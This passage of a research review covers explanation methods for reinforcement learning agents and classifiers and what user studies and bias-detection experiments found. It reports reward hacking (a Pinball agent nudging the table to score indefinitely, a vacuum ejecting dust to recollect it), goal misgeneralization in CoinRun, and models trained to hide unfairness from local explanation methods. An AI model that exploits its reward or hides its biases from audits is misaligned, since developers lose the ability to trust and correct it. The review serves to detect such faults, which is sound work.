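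Bastani and colleagues intended the tree to replace the network. Their trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth of the size of DAgger's, and earned perfect rewards in Atari Pong, in a simplified Pong and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The tree for Atari Pong took object positions as input instead of pixels. Trees this small can be checked by a verification program. In the simplified Pong, the program checked whether every ball that starts in the top half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, which would mean that the tree never loses. It found a starting position from which the tree would lose, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. No collection of clips could establish a claim about every starting position. But a developer who keeps using the network gets no guarantee from this result, because, as Milani and colleagues note in their survey, the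 explanation describes the approximation and not the original policy.

A tree with hundreds of nodes is also too large for a person to understand. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits trees to 16 leaves, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees perform worse than the best possible trees of the same size. Some policies don't fit into a small tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a small tree extracted from such a policy performs badly, and trains a tree policy from the start instead. The tree is then the agent itself, so it explains the agent's policy exactly, but this doesn't help a developer who wants to understand an existing neural agent.

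Readability also depends on the inputs. A rule about the brightness of a single pixel is hard to interpret, so some of the methods in Saulières's survey first convert the screen into a list of game objects and their positions. Others let each branch test a weighted sum of features, which makes the tree smaller but each test harder to read. Programs can be even more compact. One method fits a tree of this kind to the agent and then translates it into Python, while others search directly for a short program in a language designed for the task. Any surrogate can reflect only the states that somebody collected, and Milani and colleagues warn that it may fail in new situations.

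### Grouping states

A tree gives the action for each state but not what happens next, which a graph can add. In the abstract policy graphs of Topin and Veloso (2019), which Saulières describes, each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action and similar features matter to that choice. Each arrow gives the probability that the agent moves from one group to another, so a reader can follow the arrows to see how the agent typically behaves over time.

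The probabilities are averages over all the states in a group, so the graph can show paths that the agent never takes. For example, an agent might pick up a blue key in half its runs and a red key in the other half, and always go to the matching lock. If one node covers "in the corridor with a key", half the runs through it end at each lock. A reader following the graph from the blue key would conclude that the agent goes to the red lock half the time. Using a separate node for each key would fix this, but every such fix makes the graph larger.

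Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states by where the agent goes from them and ignore which action it takes. Their method, SSX, gives each transition a length equal to minus the logarithm of its probability under the policy. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding lengths, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one. The method groups states that likely paths connect, and within each group $\Phi$ it looks for states that many of the routes out of the group pass through:

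$$C(s,\Phi)=\sum_{s'\in\Phi,\;s'\neq s}\;\sum_{s''\notin\Phi}\mathbf{1}\bigl[s\in T(s',s'')\bigr]$$

Here $T(s',s'')$ is the set of states on the most likely path from $s'$ to $s''$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if $s$ is in this set and 0 otherwise. The method selects a few states that have high counts and are far apart, and presents them as the agent's intermediate goals.

In a grid of four rooms connected by doors, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly, and the selected states were the doors. The doors that led directly to the room with the goal ranked highest. VIPER's groups, which collect all the squares where the agent makes the same move, were scattered across the rooms. "Head for the door on the right" is easier to follow than a map of scattered squares, but any competent agent has to use the doors, so this example shows more about the layout of the rooms than about the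 policy. A small version of Pac-Man gives better evidence. Luss and colleagues trained one agent to eat food and another to hunt the ghost, and the two had different intermediate goals. The first agent's goals included eating food and then avoiding the ghost without using the power pill. The second agent's included waiting away from the pill while the ghost was near it, and heading for the ghost after eating the pill. Luss and colleagues chose the number of groups partly by what made sense to people, so some of the clarity comes from that choice and not from the agent.

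The method needs the most likely path between every pair of states, which is feasible to compute for an 11-by-11 grid but not for most games. For the larger tasks, Luss and colleagues included only the states within six or eight moves of the current one, which makes the explanation local. The same procedure gives a global explanation when the state space is small enough to include in full.

Newer methods such as ReShap (2026) combine several of these forms. ReShap's written descriptions are much easier to read than a tree with hundreds of nodes. However, the compressed features, the surrogate and the language model's description can each misrepresent the policy, and a reader who sees only the final text cannot tell whether any of them did.

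## What user studies found about explanations of agents

An explanation can describe a policy accurately and still mislead people about it. To test what people learn from explanations of an agent, researchers ask them to describe its strategy, predict its next action or choose the better of two agents. Most of these studies use games or simple driving simulators.

The first tests of HIGHLIGHTS, which selects clips of an agent's most important moments, used three Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time. Huber and colleagues report that 40 people in one experiment and 48 in another watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose the better player. They chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from random moments. The variant that avoids similar clips improved their accuracy further, mainly in the hardest comparison.

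### The Pac-Man study of 2021

Huber and colleagues then tested whether saliency maps add anything to such summaries. They recruited 133 people (134 according to their 2020 preprint) through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants played the game and passed a quiz on the rules before they saw any agent. The agents were the three trained on different rewards: the ordinary score, power pills only, and the score with a penalty for being caught.

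The study had four groups. For each agent, two groups saw five clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had selected, and the other two saw five clips of randomly chosen moments. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, shown as green highlights on the clips.

In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy in their own words and chose up to three objects from a list of six as the most important to the agent. Two of the researchers had set the points for each object before the study began. For the power pill agent, participants gained a point each for choosing power pills and Pac-Man, and lost a point for each other object they chose. Pac-Man counted because all three agents relied on their own position. In the second task, participants saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct choice.

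| Clips | Saliency maps | Correct comparisons out of 3 | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| Random | Yes | about 1.95 | 0.73 |
| Selected | No | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Selected | Yes | about 2.13 | 2.55 |

Without saliency maps, showing people selected clips instead of random ones raised the number of correct comparisons from 1.63 to 2.1 and the object score from 1.5 to 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.014 and p = 0.008), meaning chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. People who saw only random clips did little better than guessing, which would give 1.5 correct comparisons.

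Saliency maps did not significantly improve scores in either task. With selected clips, both scores stayed almost the same. With random clips, the comparison score rose slightly (p = 0.062), but the object score fell by half. The researchers had predicted an improvement and tested only for that, so their tests do not show whether the fall was due to chance.

The results for written descriptions were a little more favourable to saliency maps. Among people who saw selected clips, those who also saw saliency maps scored 2.13 for their descriptions, compared with 1.50 for those who didn't (p = 0.088). The people with maps more often noticed that the agents relied on the area right around Pac-Man. Selected clips helped people identify the agents' goals.

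The effect was probably weak partly because many participants ignored the highlights. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers in the first task mentioned them. Others misread the highlights. In pilot tests, some people judged an agent to be good when its highlights were spread across the screen, because they assumed it was considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. Earlier studies had found weak benefits from highlights for image classifiers, but Huber and colleagues point out that viewers of an agent's map have to work out how the highlighted area affects a long course of play, rather than just recognise the object that led to a label.

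People with training in AI may find saliency maps easier to use. Among the 17 such participants in the comparison task, those in the two groups with maps averaged 2.25 and 2.5 correct answers, while those who saw only selected clips averaged 1.6. Each group had only four or five of these participants, so this is only weak evidence that saliency maps suit developers better than end users.

### Why no group saw only local explanations

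The study had no group that saw only local explanations, and Huber and colleagues argue that such a group is impossible. A saliency map explains the action in one state, so someone has to choose which states to show, and that choice conveys something about the whole policy. The group that saw random clips with saliency maps came closest to having only local explanations.

Choosing which cases to explain is less of a problem outside a study, where a refused loan applicant or a passenger whose car has just braked already has a case to ask about. Researchers who compare groups must pick the cases themselves, and their choice can affect the results more than the explanation does. Participants shown the same kind of saliency map had an object score of 2.55 with selected clips and 0.73 with random ones. If a study tests a local explanation only on informative moments that the researchers picked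 by hand, part of the benefit may come from the selection.

### Explanations in terms of rewards

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits an action's Q-value by type of reward. The researchers invited 124 people to two-hour sessions in a university laboratory, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map at each of 14 decision points. Participants first predicted its target, then saw its choice together with saliency maps, bars showing six types of reward, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

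Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the groups were pooled, participants who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave p = 0.086, similar to the result for written descriptions in the Pac-Man study.

The explanations did not consistently improve predictions, and no group got better with practice. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly. When the agent did something counterintuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of saving an ally, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At three other points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen,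 and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. An explanation that helps people describe an agent can therefore make it harder for them to predict its next move.

The reward bars also revealed a fault that came from training. The agent seemed never to attack its own side if it had another option, yet its Q-values often included large penalties for damage to friendly units even when it attacked an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random to explore, and its learning algorithm had included the penalties for future accidents in the Q-values. Eight of the 124 participants noticed this, and all eight had seen reward bars. Clips of the agent's play would probably not have exposed the fault, because its behaviour looked normal. So people with no background in AI can use local explanations to find an unintended effect of an agent's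 training, although very few did in this study.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, repeated the four-group design of the Pac-Man study with reward bars in place of saliency maps. They used three Pac-Man agents and four agents in a motorway simulator. The driving agents earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. After screening, 159 online participants remained for Pac-Man and 127 for the motorway. Participants compared each pair of rewards and said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent.

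Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both games, whether the scenes were selected or random. Without reward bars, selected scenes helped only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002), and adding them to reward bars gave no significant overall gain in either game. Their failure to help in the motorway game conflicts with the earlier success of HIGHLIGHTS. Septon and colleagues suggest that the motorway simulator allows too little variety in behaviour for the choice of scenes to matter. That seems plausible, since selection is most useful when informative moments are rare.

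However, the task favoured reward bars because they display the agent's expected rewards, which are close to what participants were asked about. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. In Pac-Man, they also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars show. But participants with reward bars saw still images instead of videos, which worked against the bars.

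Even so, close preferences were hard to identify. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Of the people shown reward bars with selected scenes, 55% ranked the two correctly, compared with 44% for bars with random scenes, 26% for selected clips alone and 18% for random clips alone. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time, so the clips without bars seem to have misled people. For a Pac-Man agent with a slight preference for eating ghosts over ordinary pellets, no more than 31% of any group answered correctly.

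Explanations can also describe rewards in words. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained additional networks alongside an agent to estimate how strongly each source of reward affects each state. Their system turns the estimates into sentences, for example that the lower route passes close to dangerous blue obstacles and the upper one is safer. In their first experiment, 81 online participants predicted whether an agent in a small grid would go up or down. The researchers made sure everyone's first answer was wrong by deciding only afterwards which objects were dangerous. Participants then had two more rounds to apply what they had learned.

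| Explanation | People who predicted both rounds correctly |
|---|---|
| Sentences about rewards | 18 of 21 |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 14 of 21 |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 |
| None | 11 of 20 |

The sentences did significantly better than no explanation, but their lead over the Q-values and the heat map was not significant. Their advantage is unsurprising because they name the dangerous object, which people needed to know for the prediction. The additional networks, when combined, agreed with the agent's choice of action only 72% of the time, so people can evidently benefit from an explanation that is not fully faithful, at least on a task this simple.

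### Situations outside the usual clips

The clips in the Pac-Man study came from the agents' ordinary runs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people understand an agent better if they also see it in places it would not normally reach. The agent had learned to find a goal in a grid of four rooms, always starting from the same room, and it usually failed when it started from the room used in the test. Each participant watched ten clips. One group saw random runs, and another saw runs with moments when the policy strongly favoured one action. For the third group, a separate program steered the agent to a random reachable square before the agent took over. Participants had to choose which of three videos showed how the agent would behave in the test room.

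The group that saw unfamiliar situations was right 36% of the time, against 15% for the group that saw decisive moments and 4% for the group that saw random runs. The improvement is large, but guessing would have given 33%. The other groups' low scores are more informative. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, and one of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded. Clips of competent play seem to have encouraged this mistake. Each group had only ten people.

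In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given starting point. The three groups were right 63%, 64% and 69% of the time, with no significant difference. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 75% of the time.

Another approach is to let users choose the situations. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system in which users fill in a form to describe the clips they want to see, such as clips in which a car starts in the top lane behind another vehicle and ends in the bottom lane. The system translates the request into a logical formula about the order of events and searches a library of recorded play. In the first of two user studies, people without expert knowledge could understand and write such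 queries. In the second, participants with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in agents and did better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. They formed hypotheses about an agent's behaviour, then used more queries to confirm or reject them.

The result on finding faults therefore applies to people who are more like developers than ordinary end users. The library contains only situations from recorded runs, so a query cannot show what the agent would do in a room it never enters.

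### Comparing a policy with a familiar one

People often explain an event by contrasting it with what they expected. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether such contrasts also help explain a whole policy. Participants used a decision tree to predict moves in a maze. A complete tree gave an action at every endpoint. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the policy differed from a simple rule that participants had memorised, and referred them to that rule everywhere else. Small trees had four or five endpoints and large ones nine or ten.

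Accuracy was between 72% and 92%, with no significant differences, so the researchers mainly compared speed. People were significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was the smaller one. The contrastive tree was no faster to use even when it was about half the size of the complete one. Almost everyone could recall the memorised rule, but applying it may have cancelled the benefit of a smaller tree. The study tested how well people read trees, using randomly generated rules that the trees matched almost perfectly instead of the policies of trained agents.

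Contrastive explanations may be more useful when people are making a comparison. According to Narayanan and colleagues, Amitai and Amir found in 2022 that explaining the differences between two agents helped people choose the better one more than a separate summary of each agent did.

### Preferences and correct answers

In a pilot study by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for an agent crossing a grid and chose the one that helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations of the policy over explanations of single actions, and detailed explanations over brief ones. But the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so an explanation of it may have seemed trivial. The study measured only preference, so it does not show that the preferred explanations helped people understand the agent better.

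Preference and understanding do not always go together. The reward bars of Septon and colleagues clearly improved people's answers but did not make people more confident or satisfied than the video summaries did. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a similar result for teams of agents. Its 20 participants answered questions about coordination better with a new kind of summary than with separate graphs for each agent, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for the summary, possibly because the graphs resembled familiar flowcharts. In other studies, the two did go together. The sentences of Alabdulkarim and colleagues led to the most correct predictions and were rated the most understandable, at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for Q-values and 3.0 for heat maps.

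### What games and paid participants can show

With games, researchers can show every group the same agents, and they can mark the answers because they know which rewards each agent trained on. However, Huber and colleagues point out that nobody can yet fully determine how an agent reasons, and that an agent may not attend to the objects it is rewarded for as a person would. The questions also told participants what to look for, such as a preference between two named rewards, whereas someone searching a real system for training bias would not have this guidance.

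Experiments with online participants are a reasonable way to test whether people can understand a type of explanation after a short introduction. They are less informative about people who use a system every day or have something to lose if it fails. The first experiment of Alabdulkarim and colleagues took about ten minutes on average. Screening can also remove the people who find explanations hardest. Narayanan and colleagues, for example, excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions. Frost and colleagues suggest testing their method on developers, who would have time to get to know the agent and the explanations. Small groups make moderate effects hard to detect, so the many comparisons without a significant difference do not show that the explanations were equally good. None of these experiments tested the language-model agents now in wide use.

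The participants also had more help than most end users would have, because researchers had selected the clips from long recordings and, in some studies, broken the Q-values down into components.

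## How developers find training bias with global explanations

Developers can compare thousands of a model's explanations without having anyone select clips or cases for them. Whether they find a training bias this way depends largely on how simple it is and whether they already suspect it.

### A hypothesis from 2017

The claim that global explanations help to find bias began as a suggestion. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) listed scope among the properties that might make two tasks need the same kind of explanation. They suggested that global interpretability may be important for scientific understanding or bias detection, and local interpretability for justifying a specific decision, such as a rejected loan application. They had no experiment to support this, and proposed testing such hypotheses in inexpensive studies with simplified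 tasks.

They also explained why bias calls for explanations. A bank can check a credit model for the kinds of discrimination it has thought of, but it may be unable to list every confounding factor that could make the model discriminatory. Explanations are supposed to help with the factors it misses, so a demanding test of this claim is whether they expose a bias that nobody suspected.

Later works state the hypothesis more firmly. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) says that global interpretability is useful for diagnosing whether a model has an inherent bias or has learned an artefact, but is so hard to obtain that people usually settle for local explanations. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) uses global explanations because local ones, such as those from LIME, can misrepresent the model's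 overall structure. It adds that researchers have trained models to hide unfairness from local methods.

Gajcin and Dusparic argue that explanations of agents are needed to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a badly specified reward. Their overview assigns only one method to developers alone, a global one that looks for spurious correlations. Doshi-Velez and Kim had earlier thought that end users in anti-discrimination work might be willing to spend hours on an explanation, so the division between developers and end users is a later addition.

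### What a model can pick up in training

A classifier learns its biases from its training examples. The labels can reflect past discrimination, some groups may be rare in the data, and labelling errors can be systematic. An irrelevant detail may also coincide with one label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on marks specific to each hospital, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Neural networks tend to prefer the simpler of two useful features, so a network may learn to use such a mark instead of the signs of disease in the lung. The test images usually come from the same hospitals, so test accuracy stays high.

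An agent's biases can come from its reward, its training environment or its limited exploration. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate a faulty reward with a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect it again. The training environment can contain a regularity that is absent elsewhere, such as a goal that is always in the same place. An agent that explores too little may seldom try the actions that would reveal that two features don't always occur together.

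*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) calls an agent's reliance on such a correlation "causal confusion." In its example, a medical system learns that arm pain often accompanies heart attacks and then recommends emergency care for a minor arm injury. Arm pain is relevant to treating the injury but not to deciding whether a heart attack is urgent, so a feature can be useful in one state and misleading in another. Averaging the feature's importance over all states would hide this difference.

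### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Researchers use the name for models that reach the right answer through an irrelevant cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) looked for such cues by sorting a classifier's explanations into groups.

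Their method, spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, starts with a heatmap for each image. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation takes the classifier's output and passes it back through the network. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The scores that arrive at the pixels add up to the output. SpRAy then shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and measures the similarity of each pair. A common choice, for heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$, is

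$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad L=I-D^{-1}S$$

where $S$ is the matrix of similarities, $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of $S$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The eigenvalues of $L$ indicate how many groups there are. Suppose two heatmaps of horse photographs highlight the horse and two highlight a corner of the picture. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. Two of them come before the large jump, so there are two groups. A person then inspects a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps, and has to decide which groups reflect a legitimate way of recognising a horse.

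Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One classifier, of an older type based on Fisher vectors, recognised horses in four ways. The first used the horse and its rider, the second used hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two used a copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. The researchers confirmed what the heatmaps had suggested by editing pictures. When they cut out the tag, the classifier's score for "horse" dropped considerably, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse".

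However, the researchers had already noticed the tag while reading individual heatmaps. Their other discovery is better evidence that grouping heatmaps helps. They had inspected a neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and found nothing wrong. SpRAy then found a group of aeroplane pictures that the network recognised by their borders. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers' software had padded the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy by plotting each heatmap as a point in two dimensions, so that developers can look for clusters.

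Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied agents that play Atari games. In Pinball, a trained agent's heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. The researchers looked at the corresponding games and found that the agent nudged the table to roll the ball back and forth over a switch, scoring indefinitely. A real pinball machine would tilt and end the turn, but the simulated one let play continue. The reward encouraged this strategy, though a human player would call it cheating. The heatmaps drew attention to it, but anyone who watched a full game could also have seen it.

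An unexpected group or highlight is not always a fault. In Breakout, the heatmaps shifted during training from the ball and paddle towards the corners of the wall, where the agent had learned to dig tunnels, a strategy human players also use.

### A re-test with known shortcuts

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions. For most tasks, they built sets of 1,000 images in which an irrelevant cue nearly always matched the label. In the versions below, the cue was misleading for only ten images per class, eight for training and two for validation. The exception is a medical set of ovarian follicle images, which they used with its natural imbalance. They trained a neural network on each set and measured its accuracy for each combination of label and cue. The table gives the lowest of these accuracies before and after applying the correction method that worked best overall.

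| Task | Misleading cue | Validation accuracy | Worst group in the test | Worst group after correction | Groups found with SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 1.8% | 88.3% | Nearly perfect |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 7.3% | 51.2% | Poor for the rare cases |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 99.0% | 9.2% | 45.9% | Too poor to use |
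| Growing or early-stage follicle | Size of the follicle | 89.3% | 48.1% | 66.7% | Partly correct |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 38.2% | 52.1% | None |

An ordinary accuracy figure can reveal little about training bias. The tissue classifier correctly labeled 99% of the validation images but only 9% of the test images in its worst group.

SpRAy worked reliably only for the simple squares. In the smiling task, it assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, but only six belonged there. Its failure on gender is the most worrying for fairness. A network has to infer gender from many details, such as hair, chin and make-up, so no single region of the heatmap stands out. This also made gender harder for the blond-hair classifier to exploit, which is probably why it was less biased than most of the others.

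SpRAy often grouped the portraits by background colour instead. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour was correlated with hair colour in their small sample. If so, SpRAy may have found a real bias that they had not planted, but they had no background colour labels to check this against.

The researchers also did much of the sorting themselves, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups. They tried many settings, then outlined clusters by hand on plots. They knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results. However, the test was hard because each rare group made up 1% of the images, whereas the copyright tag had appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures.

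After finding the cue, the developer must stop the model from using it. The correction method in the table, counterfactual knowledge distillation, changes each image just enough to alter the model's answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the model was relying on the wrong feature, and the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but the experiments used a model trained on balanced data. The method doesn't need groups from SpRAy, because the teacher checks many local explanations one at a time.

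This method achieved the best average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. But in another version of the tissue task, the average stayed at 75.4% while accuracy for the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Developers therefore need to retest a corrected model, preferably with more than two validation images from each rare group.

### Planted hints and broken correlations

Researchers have mostly tested explanations of agents on biases that they planted themselves. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) added "hint pixels" to the top of the game screen, whose brightness indicated which action an expert agent would most probably choose. They then trained agents to predict the expert's choices. According to Gajcin and Dusparic's review, an agent trained this way performed well, but its saliency maps showed that it relied on the hints.

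Greydanus and colleagues knew where the hints were when they planted a bias, but they also examined a Pong agent without one. It beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But the saliency maps showed that, as the ball approached, the agent's choice depended mostly on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. Because the opponent's moves and the ball's path are fully predictable, the researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of actions that worked against this opponent.

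This is plausible but unproven. The researchers based it on their own viewing of saliency videos from three stretches of play, and they report no test against a different opponent. The agent also had a memory, so it could have tracked the ball from earlier frames even if blurring the ball in the current frame had little effect.

Gajcin and Dusparic's ReCCoVER tests for spurious correlations by altering states so that the correlations no longer hold. It first finds critical states, which the agent values more highly than any state it could reach in one step. In each critical state, it sets one feature to a new value, and keeps the altered state only if the agent has met it at most once in its recorded runs. It also trains several policies that each use only some of the features. If the agent does much worse in the altered state than one of these restricted policies, it is probably relying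 wrongly on a feature that the restricted policy lacks. If every policy fails, the altered task may be too difficult.

In the first experiment, a taxi picks up a passenger in a small grid and drives to a destination. The state includes a description of the passenger that normally matches the destination. The researchers scrambled the destination during training so that the agent would learn to use the description instead. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and flagged 4 of them, one for each possible drop-off point. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

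The second agent had learned to copy the car in front of it and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged one of two critical states, the one in which the light was red but the car in front drove on. After the researchers retrained both agents to use the features that ReCCoVER recommended, it flagged no states.

These results show that the method can recover a planted bias in a very small task. For the taxi, Gajcin and Dusparic gave the method only 4 of the 32 possible sets of features to compare, including the right one. They also examined the flagged states by hand to decide where the agent should use different features, and they describe the work as exploratory. Part of the improvement in the traffic task may have come simply from the other car sometimes running red lights during retraining, which gave the new agent experience of situations in which copying that car was a mistake.

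### The coin at the end of the level

A bias can also come from a game's ordinary design. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generates varied levels but always puts the coin at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

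A success rate alone might not have shown this bias. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, which could look as if it was seeking coins and partly succeeding. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, and the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

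Averaging saliency maps over the training levels would probably not have revealed the bias either. The coin was always beside the end wall, so a highlight there could mean that the agent was pursuing the coin or that it was trying to reach the end. Langosco and colleagues told these apart by changing the environment. They also considered whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, and further experiments supported the latter.

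They also found that the agents' actor, which chose actions, and critic, which estimated future reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin. A developer who relies on an explanation of the critic's estimates could therefore identify a goal that the actor doesn't pursue.

Once developers know about the bias, they can reduce it by varying the training levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to seek coins throughout the level. In a maze game, though, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using the location of the cheese as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

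The coin case also suggests a limit to looking for behaviours associated with success across many runs, as Chaduvula and colleagues do for language-model agents. If success is measured by the training reward, a habit that exploits the reward will appear among the successful behaviours, and the developer still has to recognise it as unintended.

### Biases that nobody suspects

Langosco and colleagues' test worked because they thought to move the coin. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations can help a developer who doesn't already suspect a specific bias.

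Researchers trained classifiers to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, to assess knee X-rays for arthritis, and to recognise dog breeds. For some models, they added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as biased if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the class trained with the signal, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

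The researchers then compared heatmaps from four attribution methods, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For hand X-rays with the tag, the biased model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. The methods could therefore show a visible tag that the developer knew to include. But the normal model's heatmaps also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against this ideal, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the normal model was biased. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

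For X-rays without the tag, the similarity between the biased and normal models' heatmaps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. But by their own rule of thumb, scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the methods produced rather different heatmaps for the two models. This difference is of little use to a developer who has no normal model to compare with the biased one.

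They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, with warning |
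|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the biased model lower than people who saw none, but they did not reject it. With a warning, only those who used TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as stripes, for which someone has supplied examples. Its explanations are global, but they cover only the concepts the developer has thought to test. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend these methods for confirming a suspicion about a visible signal.

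Their experiments did not include clustering. SpRAy is designed for developers who have the training data, and therefore the tagged images, but may not know that the tag matters. The aeroplane padding example shows that SpRAy can work, but Delzer and Bender's results show that it fails easily when the cue is subtle or the exceptions are rare.

Another reply, from Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, is that explanations may contain evidence of a bias even when people cannot see it. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal models. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation whether a biased or a normal model had produced it, and tested it on models not used in its training. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80 to 89% with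 influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. With influential examples, it was still right 71 to 86% of the time for images that had no planted signal and belonged to unaffected classes.

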